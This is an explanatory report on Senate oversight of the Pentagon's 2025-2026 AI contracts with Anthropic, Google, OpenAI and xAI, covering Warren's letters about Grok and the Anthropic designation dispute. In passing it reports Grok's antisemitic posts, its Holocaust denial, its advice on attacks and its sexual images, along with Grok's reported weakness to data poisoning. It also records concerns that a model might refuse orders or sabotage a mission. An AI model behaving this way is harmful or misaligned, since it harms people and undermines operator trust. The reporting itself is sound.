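# Senate Armed Services scrutiny of the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

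## The July 2025 contracts and the committee's powers over them

In the summer of 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War) signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The four were Anthropic, maker of the Claude models; Google; OpenAI; and Elon Musk's xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok. The agreements began as prototype projects, but by the spring of 2026 they had led to deals for the military's classified networks and to an open break between the Pentagon and Anthropic over the limits a supplier may place on the use of its models.

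Some of the most persistent questions about these contracts have come from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon and writes the Senate's version of the annual defense bill. Republicans have held the majority in the Senate, and therefore on the committee, since January 2025. Roger Wicker of Mississippi is the chairman, and Jack Reed of Rhode Island is the ranking member, the senior Democrat. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who has written repeatedly to the Pentagon about the contracts, also sits on the committee.

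### What the Pentagon bought

OpenAI received the first award. According to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025), the company was to build prototypes for national security problems "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means the Pentagon's office and business operations. On July 14 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which works to speed the military's adoption of AI, announced the other three awards and presented all four as one effort to "develop agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). An agentic system carries out steps as well as writing text. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) gives the example of a generative model that can plan a vacation and an agent that can also book the hotel on the traveler's credit card.

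*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon did not name the missions covered by "a variety of mission areas", though it had earlier expressed interest in using AI for intelligence analysis, logistics and similar work. The companies were a little more specific about their products. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms* reported that Google was to supply its own chips for training models, AI agents, and access to its data infrastructure in the contiguous United States. In *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025), an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that all uses had to follow company policies, which at the time prohibited "the development or use of weapons". That prohibition is in tension with a contract for warfighting prototypes, although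 a good deal of warfighting, such as planning, supply and reading intelligence reports, does not directly involve weapons.

The Pentagon justified the awards by arguing that private companies already had the best models, so the military should buy and adapt them. CDAO called this a "commercial-first approach" and added that the companies would learn what national security work requires. Breaking Defense pointed out that reformers in Congress had long pushed the Pentagon to look past its traditional contractors for better and cheaper technology.

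Each award is a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". An other transaction agreement is a binding deal that, according to Calibre Defence's *Defence AI*, lets the Pentagon fund research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern traditional contracts. This makes it quick and appealing to companies that have never kept their books the way a defense contractor must, but it also leaves fewer of the usual checks in place. One expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for its article *The rise of the military-technology complex*, that such agreements are a perfect vehicle for sweetheart deals.

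That remark is about the form and is not evidence about these four awards, all of which the federal procurement data list as competed. A former Pentagon contracting official, quoted in a release from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), complained about xAI's contract in particular, saying it "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months.

If the Pentagon held a competition for a prototype and the prototype succeeds, the law allows it to award a follow-on production contract without a second competition. A small prototype award can therefore be worth far more to a company than its stated value.

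### How much money

The $200 million figure for each contract is a ceiling, the most the government may spend. The amount it has legally committed is called an obligation. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists $1,999,998 obligated at the time of award for each of Anthropic, Google and AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be xAI's contracting entity. OpenAI's June notice lists the same amount. Across the four contracts, the Pentagon had therefore committed about $8 million of a possible $800 million, or one percent.

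OpenAI's award guaranteed only one percent of its headline value, which press coverage did not always make clear. In June 2025 Breaking Defense contrasted the award with big Pentagon technology contracts that run for many years and guarantee only a small share of their headline value. The contrast was accurate about the length of the deal but not about the guaranteed share.

On the public record, the Pentagon's obligation to OpenAI has risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999. That figure comes from HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page in a commercial database of federal contracts, which shows the agreement as last modified on March 31, 2026. The other three records, HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* for Anthropic, *HQ08832590013* for Google and *HQ08832590015* for xAI, still show the original $1,999,998, but they date from August 2025 and would miss any later change. By the end of March 2026, OpenAI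 had already agreed to extend its work to classified networks. Either the Pentagon is paying for that work under another entry, or it had not yet committed the money, or the database is behind. An obligation is a promise to pay, and none of these records gives the amount a company has actually received.

The sources also differ on how long the agreements last. The official notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026. Anthropic described its deal as a two-year agreement, and the database entries for Anthropic, Google and xAI run to July 2027. OpenAI's entry originally ended in June 2026, but an amendment moved the date to June 2027.

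The contracts are small by Pentagon standards. For 2026 alone, the department requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, according to the Brennan Center for Justice study *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). OpenAI was reporting $10 billion a year in revenue when it signed. The money alone probably explains little of either side's interest, and the contract papers give a better idea of what each wanted.

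### The papers released in September 2026

The public saw those papers only because The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, obtaining more than 400 pages of agreements and amendments, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes a relationship that goes well beyond selling software. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to warfighting and automated decisions. Those prototypes later became the basis for the tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

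All four agreements provide for sharing information in both directions. The Pentagon could give the companies test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google was also to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible AI. Engineers and policy staff from all four companies would join the military in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations around a table. The stated hope was that this would help refine the models for areas including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

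Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the terms show engineers working with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". Her reading goes further than the clauses The Intercept quotes, which are broader and vaguer. But "autonomous systems" and "warfighting" could cover what she describes, and the redactions make her reading hard to rule out.

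The contracts also required the companies to provide "risk forecasting", meaning predictions of the dangers their next models might bring. The rationale is that developers see new capabilities before anyone else does, so their warnings can help the military prepare. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that a company reporting on the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest, and argued for independent assessment. A developer's forecast is useful evidence, but it would be a poor substitute for outside testing. An oversight committee would need to find out whether the Pentagon also pays for outside testing, because the clauses quoted by The Intercept do not settle that.

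Later versions of the agreements added deliverables. The government redacted the descriptions of these additions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so the available record does not explain how a prototype project grew.

A passage in OpenAI's contract about how often its models refuse requests caused a separate argument. AI models are trained to refuse some requests; the consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, declined to help The Intercept rank targets for drone strikes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that an updated version of the contract, labeled P00003, called for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security uses that "have minimal refusal rates". Another document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed to a version labeled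 P00003.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both denied that the phrase was in the final contract. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the document looked like an earlier draft proposed by the department, and that the department had agreed to drop the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company. But The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and said days later that it was not the final text. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date.

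There is little dispute that the Pentagon asked for the language, since OpenAI's own denial attributes the draft to the department. Whether OpenAI agreed to it is unproven, and only the signed text would settle the matter. It is also unclear how much the phrase would have permitted. Khlaaf takes it to mean few safeguards or none. A milder reading is that the military did not want a model that refuses ordinary questions about munitions, which a planner might ask routinely.

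### What the committee can do about it

The Armed Services Committee could obtain the executed text of the contracts by subpoena. Its rules require a majority of members to authorize one, so the Democrats cannot issue one alone. Enforcing a subpoena against an executive department is slow and uncertain, but the companies also have copies of their contracts and weaker grounds than the Pentagon for refusing. The committee can also call Pentagon officials and company executives to testify, in public or, for classified matters, in closed session.

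The committee's strongest tool is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. Congress can use it to forbid a practice, attach conditions to a program or order the Pentagon to report on one. After the committee writes its draft, senators may offer amendments on the floor, negotiators reconcile the Senate and House versions, and both chambers vote on the result, as the law firm Mintz (2025) explained of that year's bill. Separate appropriations bills supply the money.

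Reporting requirements matter more than usual for prototype agreements like these. In 2025, the law required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in advance only if it expected such an agreement to cost more than $500 million, including options. The four awards, at $200 million each, were well below that threshold. Unless Congress writes a specific reporting requirement into law, it may learn little more than the public does. Toh and Ayoub found that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from both Congress and the public.

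The committee also has leverage over nominations. It examines the president's nominees for senior Pentagon posts before the full Senate votes, and senators can use the hearings to extract commitments. One such post is under secretary for research and engineering, held by Emil Michael, whose office is now listed as the awarding agency on OpenAI's database entry. This leverage mostly ends with confirmation, and the head of CDAO does not need Senate confirmation.

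Members of the committee also have to weigh the AI industry's growing campaign contributions. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists examined nine AI firms with recent CDAO awards or large stakes in companies that won them, and found that the firms and their employees gave about 60 percent more to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy between 2022 and 2024. The sums are still modest next to those of the largest defense contractors, and the increase does not show that anyone's vote changed.

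A senator writing alone has none of the committee's compulsory powers. The Justice Department has maintained since 2017 that individual members of Congress, including ranking minority members, have no authority to conduct oversight unless a chamber or committee delegates it. Agencies often answer individual members' letters, but they face no penalty if they decline. On July 6, 2026, Warren (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for the full contract language of the eight classified-network agreements that the Pentagon had announced in May, with answers due in two weeks. She said that earlier requests from Congress had revealed only that the contracts allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems, and she complained of the department's "continued refusal" to provide answers. Two months later The Intercept had its 400 pages through a records lawsuit, in which a judge can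 order disclosure.

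## Elizabeth Warren's questions about xAI and Grok

Warren started asking how the Pentagon buys AI before it signed any of the four agreements. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to keep their AI purchases competitive and avoid depending on one vendor, but it exempted national security systems. On May 28 Warren wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would address both issues (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Hegseth on DoD AI Contracting, Pushes for Competition*, 2025).

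Warren's main concern was vendor lock-in. An agency that builds its systems around one company's product may find switching so expensive that the company can raise prices without losing the customer. MeriTalk reported that she asked how the department would avoid this, how it would treat intellectual property, and how it would ensure that vendors kept government data only when a contract required it. She wanted answers by June 11.

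These questions were general and had some Republican support. Eric Schmitt, a Republican committee member from Missouri, had recently joined Warren in reintroducing a bill on competition in the Pentagon's AI and cloud contracts. The letter also came a week after Reuters reported that Musk's team at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting operation, was expanding its use of Grok to analyze government data. Taylor and Ulmer wrote in *US senator calls for AI competition in Pentagon contracting* that this may have broken conflict-of-interest laws and put sensitive information on millions of Americans at risk.

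### A late addition

In early July, an update to Grok led the chatbot to post racist and antisemitic remarks on X, Musk's social network, and to call itself "MechaHitler". The Pentagon announced xAI's award about a week later (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*). Task & Purpose found that Grok still appeared to be using the name that afternoon. A department representative told Mathews that the Pentagon was "excited to work" with xAI and the other companies.

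The Pentagon presumably chose xAI before the posts appeared, since even a quick prototype agreement takes time to negotiate. The posts are therefore poor evidence of how it made the choice. But the Pentagon could still have delayed the announcement or explained what it had done to check the product.

On July 22, NBC News reported, citing a former defense employee, that xAI had been a late addition to the group. Warren relied on such reports in her next letter. The Verge's article on that letter, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, adds that, according to these reports, the Pentagon had not considered xAI for such work before March 2025.

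That date attracted attention because it falls within Musk's time in government. The timing could also be innocent, since xAI was only two years old and young companies with new products often join a selection after it has begun. One former employee's account is not enough to establish which explanation is correct.

### The letter of September 10, 2025

Warren's second letter was about xAI alone. She acknowledged the awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but called xAI's award "uniquely troubling", and her press secretary confirmed that she had not written to Hegseth about the other awards, according to DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI*.

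Warren's first suspicion was that Musk had received "inappropriate or undue consideration". Until May 2025 he was a special government employee, a temporary federal appointee under looser ethics rules than regular staff. His government job, his ownership of xAI and the date of the award are on record, but his influence on the award is an inference, which Warren worded as a question.

Some evidence suggests that xAI did not receive special help. By July Musk had left the government and quarreled publicly with President Trump, who had threatened in June to cut all federal contracts with Musk's companies. The other three companies received the same $200 million ceiling, and federal procurement data list xAI's award as competitively awarded. But Musk and Trump were still allies in March, when xAI reportedly came under consideration, so the later quarrel does not rule out help at that stage. Musk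 also kept some connections to the administration. Mathews noted that Katie Miller, the wife of Trump's deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, had gone to work for xAI.

Warren was also worried about what Musk had learned in office. He had access to sensitive contracting, national security and personnel data, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"* (2025). MeriTalk's *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon's Use of Musk's Grok AI* quotes her as writing that he and his companies "may be improperly benefitting" from it. No one has proven that xAI used any of this data.

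Warren also saw a risk in the contract, because she had found no sign that it limited Musk's ability to collect and use data on national security or on his competitors. DefenseScoop reported her concern that xAI might train its models on servicemembers' personal data. The contract was not public in September 2025, so an outsider could not have seen such a limit even if it existed.

Warren's argument about dependence on one supplier followed from her argument about data. If xAI could keep and use what it learned inside the Pentagon, it would gain an advantage rivals could not easily match, and the department would find it harder to switch suppliers. This was her weakest point at the time, because the Pentagon had just signed four competing developers, and Dawn described the awards as addressing the competition concerns she had raised in May. The argument also applies to the other three companies,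 whose contracts, like xAI's, provide for the Pentagon to share information with them.

She had much better evidence that Grok was unreliable. The chatbot had given wrong names, dates and details when asked about historical events and natural disasters. It had denied the Holocaust and repeatedly brought up false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa, and after the July update it recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts. Musk had asked X users to help train it on things "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". Warren also cited an article by the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, who found that Grok would give advice on committing murders and terrorist attacks.

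Warren's office conceded that factual errors are common to all generative AI. The incidents also didn't directly show how the Pentagon's version would behave, because they involved the public chatbot and xAI had said it would build custom models for national security customers. A custom model can have different instructions and filters, but it usually starts from the same underlying model, so it was reasonable to worry that the flaws would carry over.

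Testing could have settled the question, but DefenseScoop reported that experts were unsure how much testing the Pentagon would do. The department had cut its operational test office, and it was unclear whether CDAO still had anyone working on responsible AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently added safeguards because their models might soon be able to help someone make biological or chemical weapons. xAI had not mentioned any such safeguards.

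Warren gave Hegseth until September 24 to reply. She asked:

- whether officials had ever discussed the contract with Musk while he was a special government employee;
- whether the contract had gone through a "DOGE review";
- what work xAI was to do, and how its contract differed from the other three;
- how the Pentagon planned to use Grok in its operations;
- who would be accountable for any operational or security failures that Grok caused.

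### What would count as a conflict of interest

The main federal conflict-of-interest statute is a criminal law, and it covers less than people usually mean by "conflict of interest." Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, restated its test in a letter dated March 20, 2025, before his confirmation (Office of Government Ethics, 2025). He promised not to "participate personally and substantially in any particular matter" that he knew would directly and predictably affect his own finances.

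A contract award is clearly a particular matter. Recommending a company or giving advice can count as participation, even if someone else makes the final decision. Owning shares in a contractor is not in itself an offense. An official can comply with the law by staying out of the matter, selling the shares or getting a waiver.

The statute also covers special government employees. Musk had a financial interest in xAI, so the legal question is whether he took part in the award before he left. Warren's first two questions addressed this directly. A passing conversation with an official would probably not break the law, but a recommendation from Musk could, as could a review of the contract by DOGE staff acting on his instructions. A separate ethics rule forbids federal employees to use nonpublic government information for private gain, whether or not a contract is involved.

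Warren's staff had already listed Musk's possible conflicts of interest in *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* in June 2025. They alleged dozens of questionable actions and argued that some may have violated the statute, but acknowledged that not every action was illegal.

The questions about Michael rest on his financial disclosures. In March 2025 he reported a stake in xAI worth between $500,000 and $1 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*. He took office on May 20, according to *Honorable Emil Michael sworn in as Under Secretary of War* (2025), from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. He still owned the shares in July, when the Pentagon announced xAI's award, and on December 22, when it announced another agreement with the company.

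Four days before that second agreement, the Office of Government Ethics issued Michael a certificate of divestiture, which lets an official defer capital gains tax on assets sold to avoid a conflict of interest. He sold the stake on January 9, 2026, for between $5 million and $25 million.

IBTimes UK put his gain at $24 million, close to the highest figure consistent with his disclosure forms. Officials report their holdings in broad ranges, so the shares could have risen by as little as $4 million after the March disclosure. Even that would be a large gain for an official whose department was doing business with the company.

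Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told reporters that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defense official keep AI stock while working on AI matters. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations", but did not answer specific questions.

The disclosures show that Michael owned the shares, but not that he took part in either decision about xAI. CDAO made the July awards before it came under Michael's office in August 2025. The December agreement is harder to explain, because by then he was responsible for the department's dealings with AI companies. If he recused himself, the Pentagon could clear up much of the matter by releasing the recusal. IBTimes UK reported no holdings by Michael in Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, and did not examine the finances of Doug Matty, who headed CDAO when it made the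 awards.

### GenAI.mil and the February 2026 letter

The December agreement was meant to bring Grok to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal portal for commercial AI models. The department had launched the portal earlier that month for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. In January 2026, Hegseth announced in a speech at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Grok would join it.

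Grok was then causing another scandal by generating fake sexual images of real people. Researchers estimated that it had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. State attorneys general and several US allies opened investigations.

On February 9, Democratic senators Jon Ossoff, Chris Van Hollen, Adam Schiff, Richard Durbin, John Hickenlooper and Raphael Warnock wrote to Hegseth about the plan (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). None of them sits on the Armed Services Committee. They asked whether the Pentagon had reviewed Grok's record and compared it with other models before the announcement, and how it would prevent racist, antisemitic or sexual output.

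They also asked who outside the Pentagon would be able to see the prompts staff typed into Grok, its answers and its logs. Prompts can be revealing in themselves. For example, an officer who asks about fuel supplies along a certain road discloses an interest in that road. SpaceX, itself a defense contractor, had just acquired xAI, and the senators wanted to know whether it would gain access to this material. They also asked how the department would protect servicemembers' data, since Hegseth had promised in his speech to make "all appropriate data" available for AI. They set a deadline of March 2.

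### Classified access and Warren's March letter

A week before that deadline, Axios reported that xAI and the Pentagon had reached a deal to use Grok in classified systems, a much bigger step than adding it to an office portal. On February 27 the Wall Street Journal reported that federal agencies had raised concerns about Grok, including the General Services Administration, which buys technology for civilian agencies, and the National Security Agency (NSA). A classified NSA review had found security concerns specific to Grok.

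Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth again on March 15 and asked for answers by March 30. She argued that a leak from Grok could expose military plans and intelligence work and endanger service members. As evidence that Grok had leaked data, she cited the hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations that appeared in Google search results in 2025. They became searchable after users pressed a "share" button that created public web links. This was a serious privacy failure, but it came from a feature of a consumer website, and classified networks are not connected to Google. The incident is better evidence about xAI's care with data than about how Grok would behave on a military system.

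Warren's concern about data poisoning was more directly relevant. In a poisoning attack, someone plants false or manipulated material in a model's training data to make it give wrong answers. The attacker can do this without breaking into the network where the military runs the model. People who had reviewed Grok for the government told the Journal that recent testing had shown it to be more susceptible to poisoning than other models. Musk's use of X posts for training makes the claim plausible, since anyone can post on X. But neither the testing nor the NSA's review is public, so outsiders cannot judge how large the difference was or whether xAI has since reduced it.

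The Journal also reported that the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI had circulated internal memos about Grok's safety problems. He later stepped down, partly because he believed safety had become an afterthought in the department's push to adopt AI. Warren asked for a summary of his concerns and of those that remained unresolved.

Warren also requested the classified-use agreement and all communications about it with Musk, his representatives and xAI's employees. She asked whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing and evaluation, whether it planned to use Grok in critical operational systems, and what would prevent the model from contributing to mistaken targeting decisions. According to her office's *Warren Raises Questions About Pentagon Granting Classified Access to Elon Musk's Grok* (2026), it was still unclear what security assurances xAI had given or whether the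 Pentagon had evaluated them.

### The replies

No substantive answer to any of these letters has become public. When DefenseScoop asked in September 2025 whether Hegseth would respond to Warren, a Pentagon spokesperson said only that "the department responds directly to the author", so a private reply is possible. xAI did not respond to questions from Mathews in July 2025 or from DefenseScoop in September.

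Later correspondence suggests that the Pentagon did not send Warren its February agreement with xAI. When she complained on July 6, 2026, that the Pentagon was withholding contract details, she also asked how xAI's February terms differed from those the Pentagon announced in May, which she would hardly have needed to ask if she had the agreement. The complaint itself does not prove that her Grok letters went unanswered, because the earlier request she cited was a March 23 letter about Anthropic.

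One of the most informative official statements about Grok's military use came from an unrelated lawsuit. The NAACP had accused xAI of illegally polluting the air around its data center near Memphis, and the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the case on national security grounds. In a sworn statement supporting the request, Cameron Stanley, by then the head of CDAO, wrote that Grok had helped US forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in four days of the war with Iran (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*). Stanley described the data center as vital to missions that included targeting and intelligence.

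The statement largely answers Warren's question about operational use, but it leaves open whether Grok helped choose targets or did supporting work such as writing reports and planning supplies, both of which Stanley also mentioned. He was trying to persuade a judge that the military needed the data center, so he had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance. He gave no error rate and did not describe how people checked the model's work.

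On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. An official told Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, that a diverse set of American models would give military personnel "the tools they need to act with confidence". The official also said the department was building a system that "prevents AI vendor lock", the danger Warren had raised in May 2025. With three companies' models on the portal, the Pentagon can fairly claim progress on that point.

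The department also announced that Grok had cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for handling sensitive but unclassified data. The clearance is relevant to Warren's and Ossoff's questions about data protection, but it concerns the security of the computing environment, and a model in a secure environment can still give wrong or offensive answers.

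## The Anthropic dispute and the classified-network agreements of 2026

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing how to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to drop its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and against lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine chooses and attacks targets without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, most of which neither side disputes.

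Both restrictions had always applied to the military's use of Claude, including when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and the July 2025 contract. But on January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth argued that a supplier should not make military policy. The president and his appointees answer to voters, Congress and the courts for how the armed forces fight, and a software company's executives do not. On this view, the law already sets the limits, and if it is too weak, Congress can tighten it for every supplier at once. Separate rules from each company would also make it harder for commanders to know which model would do which job.

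The Pentagon also had practical worries. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's restrictions. An officer with minutes to respond to an attack could not rely on that. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the raid on Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. The district court noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

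As part of Anthropic's case, Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, the company argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address". For example, Warren pointed out in July that the Pentagon regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Analysts would need a long time to build a profile of each person from such data, but a model could do it quickly. A promise to stay within the law would therefore offer little protection against the surveillance Anthropic feared.

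Amodei accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This weakens the complaint about a corporate veto, because declining to sell something does not give a company command over the buyer. But *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (Tiron, 2026) reports that until shortly before the break, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could operate in the Pentagon's classified cloud. In practice, its terms therefore limited what the military could do there with AI.

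### The deadline of February 27

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry in emergencies, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. Critics noted that Hegseth was treating Claude as a danger in one threat and as essential in the other. A defender of Hegseth could reply that a supplier's refusals are most dangerous when the military depends on that supplier.

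Most senators who spoke up before the deadline wanted more time. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* quoted Gary Peters of Michigan, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, as saying that the administration had signed a contract and "now they're trying to break it". Elissa Slotkin, the committee's other Michigan Democrat, blamed Congress for never setting clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican whom Axios identified as a committee member, asked why the two sides were fighting in public and said Congress needed to weigh in on a tool that could lead to mass surveillance.

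Wicker, the committee's chairman, was calmer. He expected the two sides to settle, and said "there are other sources" if Anthropic did not want to follow the Pentagon's plan. He treated the dispute as an ordinary disagreement between a buyer and a seller that competition could resolve. That was a reasonable view of the contract, but it did not address what the Pentagon might do with a model from a more willing seller.

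On February 27 Wicker and Reed also joined Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and Chris Coons of Delaware, the senior Republican and Democrat on the defense appropriations subcommittee, in signing a private letter about the dispute. McConnell and Coons do not sit on the Armed Services Committee. The four lead the Senate's work on the Pentagon's policies and budget, so their letter carried more weight than an individual senator's.

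At 3:47 p.m. that day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation in a post that forbade anyone who does business with the military to "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The committee received formal notice the next week. Tiron reported that Hegseth also notified congressional leaders and several other committees, including Appropriations and Intelligence. Hegseth wrote that Anthropic's usage restrictions created national security risks and that "less intrusive measures" were not reasonably available. The law he cited requires such a notice to explain the basis for the decision. The district court later found that his letters did not describe any less intrusive measure that the Pentagon had considered.

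### OpenAI's agreement and Warren's March letters

Hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal respected two principles: a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These sounded much like the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its Pentagon business. OpenAI said it would run the models only in the cloud, where it could check that users kept to its limits. It also said the agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA.

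Critics soon found gaps in the published terms, and Altman conceded that the rushed announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy". In early March OpenAI said the Pentagon had agreed to amend the contract. Under the new wording, OpenAI's systems "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The amendment also prohibited "deliberate" tracking or monitoring.

On March 23 Warren (2026) wrote to Hegseth and Altman about these events. She objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", because the government collects much of its data on Americans incidentally, while looking for something else. Someone could store that data and search it later. She asked Altman whether such a search would count as deliberate, and whether OpenAI would cut off the Pentagon if it crossed a red line. She also asked how much OpenAI's security-cleared staff could see on a classified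 network, where tight restrictions on access could keep the company from learning of violations and enforcing its limits.

Her letter to Hegseth was mainly about the designation. She argued that the Pentagon could simply have ended Anthropic's contract or kept Claude on unclassified systems, but had instead used a label it had never before applied to an American company. She asked for the evidence of a security threat, the less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered, and the terms it had offered each company. She also asked whether US forces had used Claude in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement.

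Her office described the letters as an investigation in *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026), though she again wrote as an individual senator. She set a deadline of April 6.

### Eight agreements and a hearing

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight companies accepted "lawful operational use". The Pentagon said the deals would prevent dependence on one vendor and help personnel make decisions in complex operations. It also reported that more than 1.3 million employees had used its AI tools in five months, as evidence that its adoption of AI was working, but that figure does not measure the tools' accuracy.

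Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, questioned Michael about Anthropic at a hearing of its Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities. The transcript in *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*, published by Kelly's office, is undated. Michael mentioned that Nvidia and Microsoft had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the hearing most likely took place in May or June 2026.

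Kelly asked him why troops were still using Claude against Iran if it could sabotage a mission or refuse an order in the middle of a fight. Kelly also asked why, if Claude was safe enough to use in a war, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic under a law that Kelly said Congress wrote for foreign spies.

Michael answered that the Pentagon had stopped all updates from Anthropic and frozen access to the cloud where Claude ran, so no one could change the model during a battle. Kelly replied that the frozen version must then be safe. Michael disagreed, saying that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management, targeting an adversary's military infrastructure, directly intercepting something like a drone, and developing weapons. The military was avoiding such uses because those limits "could still be built into the code".

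That is a coherent answer about the transition. A frozen model can't receive a malicious update, but it can still refuse a request if its developer trained it to. The answer also suggests that the Pentagon had a milder option than the designation, which was to freeze the model, limit it to permitted uses and replace it. Michael was describing the existing terms, most of which Anthropic had offered to drop. The two restrictions it insisted on would not obviously have blocked any of the uses he listed, as long as a person made the decision to kill.

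Kelly thought the Pentagon was punishing a company for asking questions. Michael replied that the Pentagon's terms were not unreasonable, because "every other major AI company" had agreed to them. When Kelly asked how many had done so after Anthropic's dismissal, Michael said all of them. He denied that they had learned from what happened to Anthropic, then conceded that "maybe OpenAI" had tried to take a competitor's place. The subcommittee's chair, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, gave Michael time to respond and pointed out that he had already listed the companies that would fill the gap.

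The companies' agreement is decent evidence that large suppliers can tolerate an "any lawful use" term, but weaker evidence that the term is wise. They signed after watching the government try to cut a competitor off from every defense contractor.

### Warren's July letter

In her July 6 letter, Warren asked what the eight contracts permitted, whether they all had the same wording, what changes the parties had proposed, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of the other suppliers narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic. Press reports had quoted officials as hoping that the new deals would push Anthropic to give in, and she suspected the Pentagon of using the other suppliers as leverage. Buyers routinely do this, and on its own it is much less troubling than the designation.

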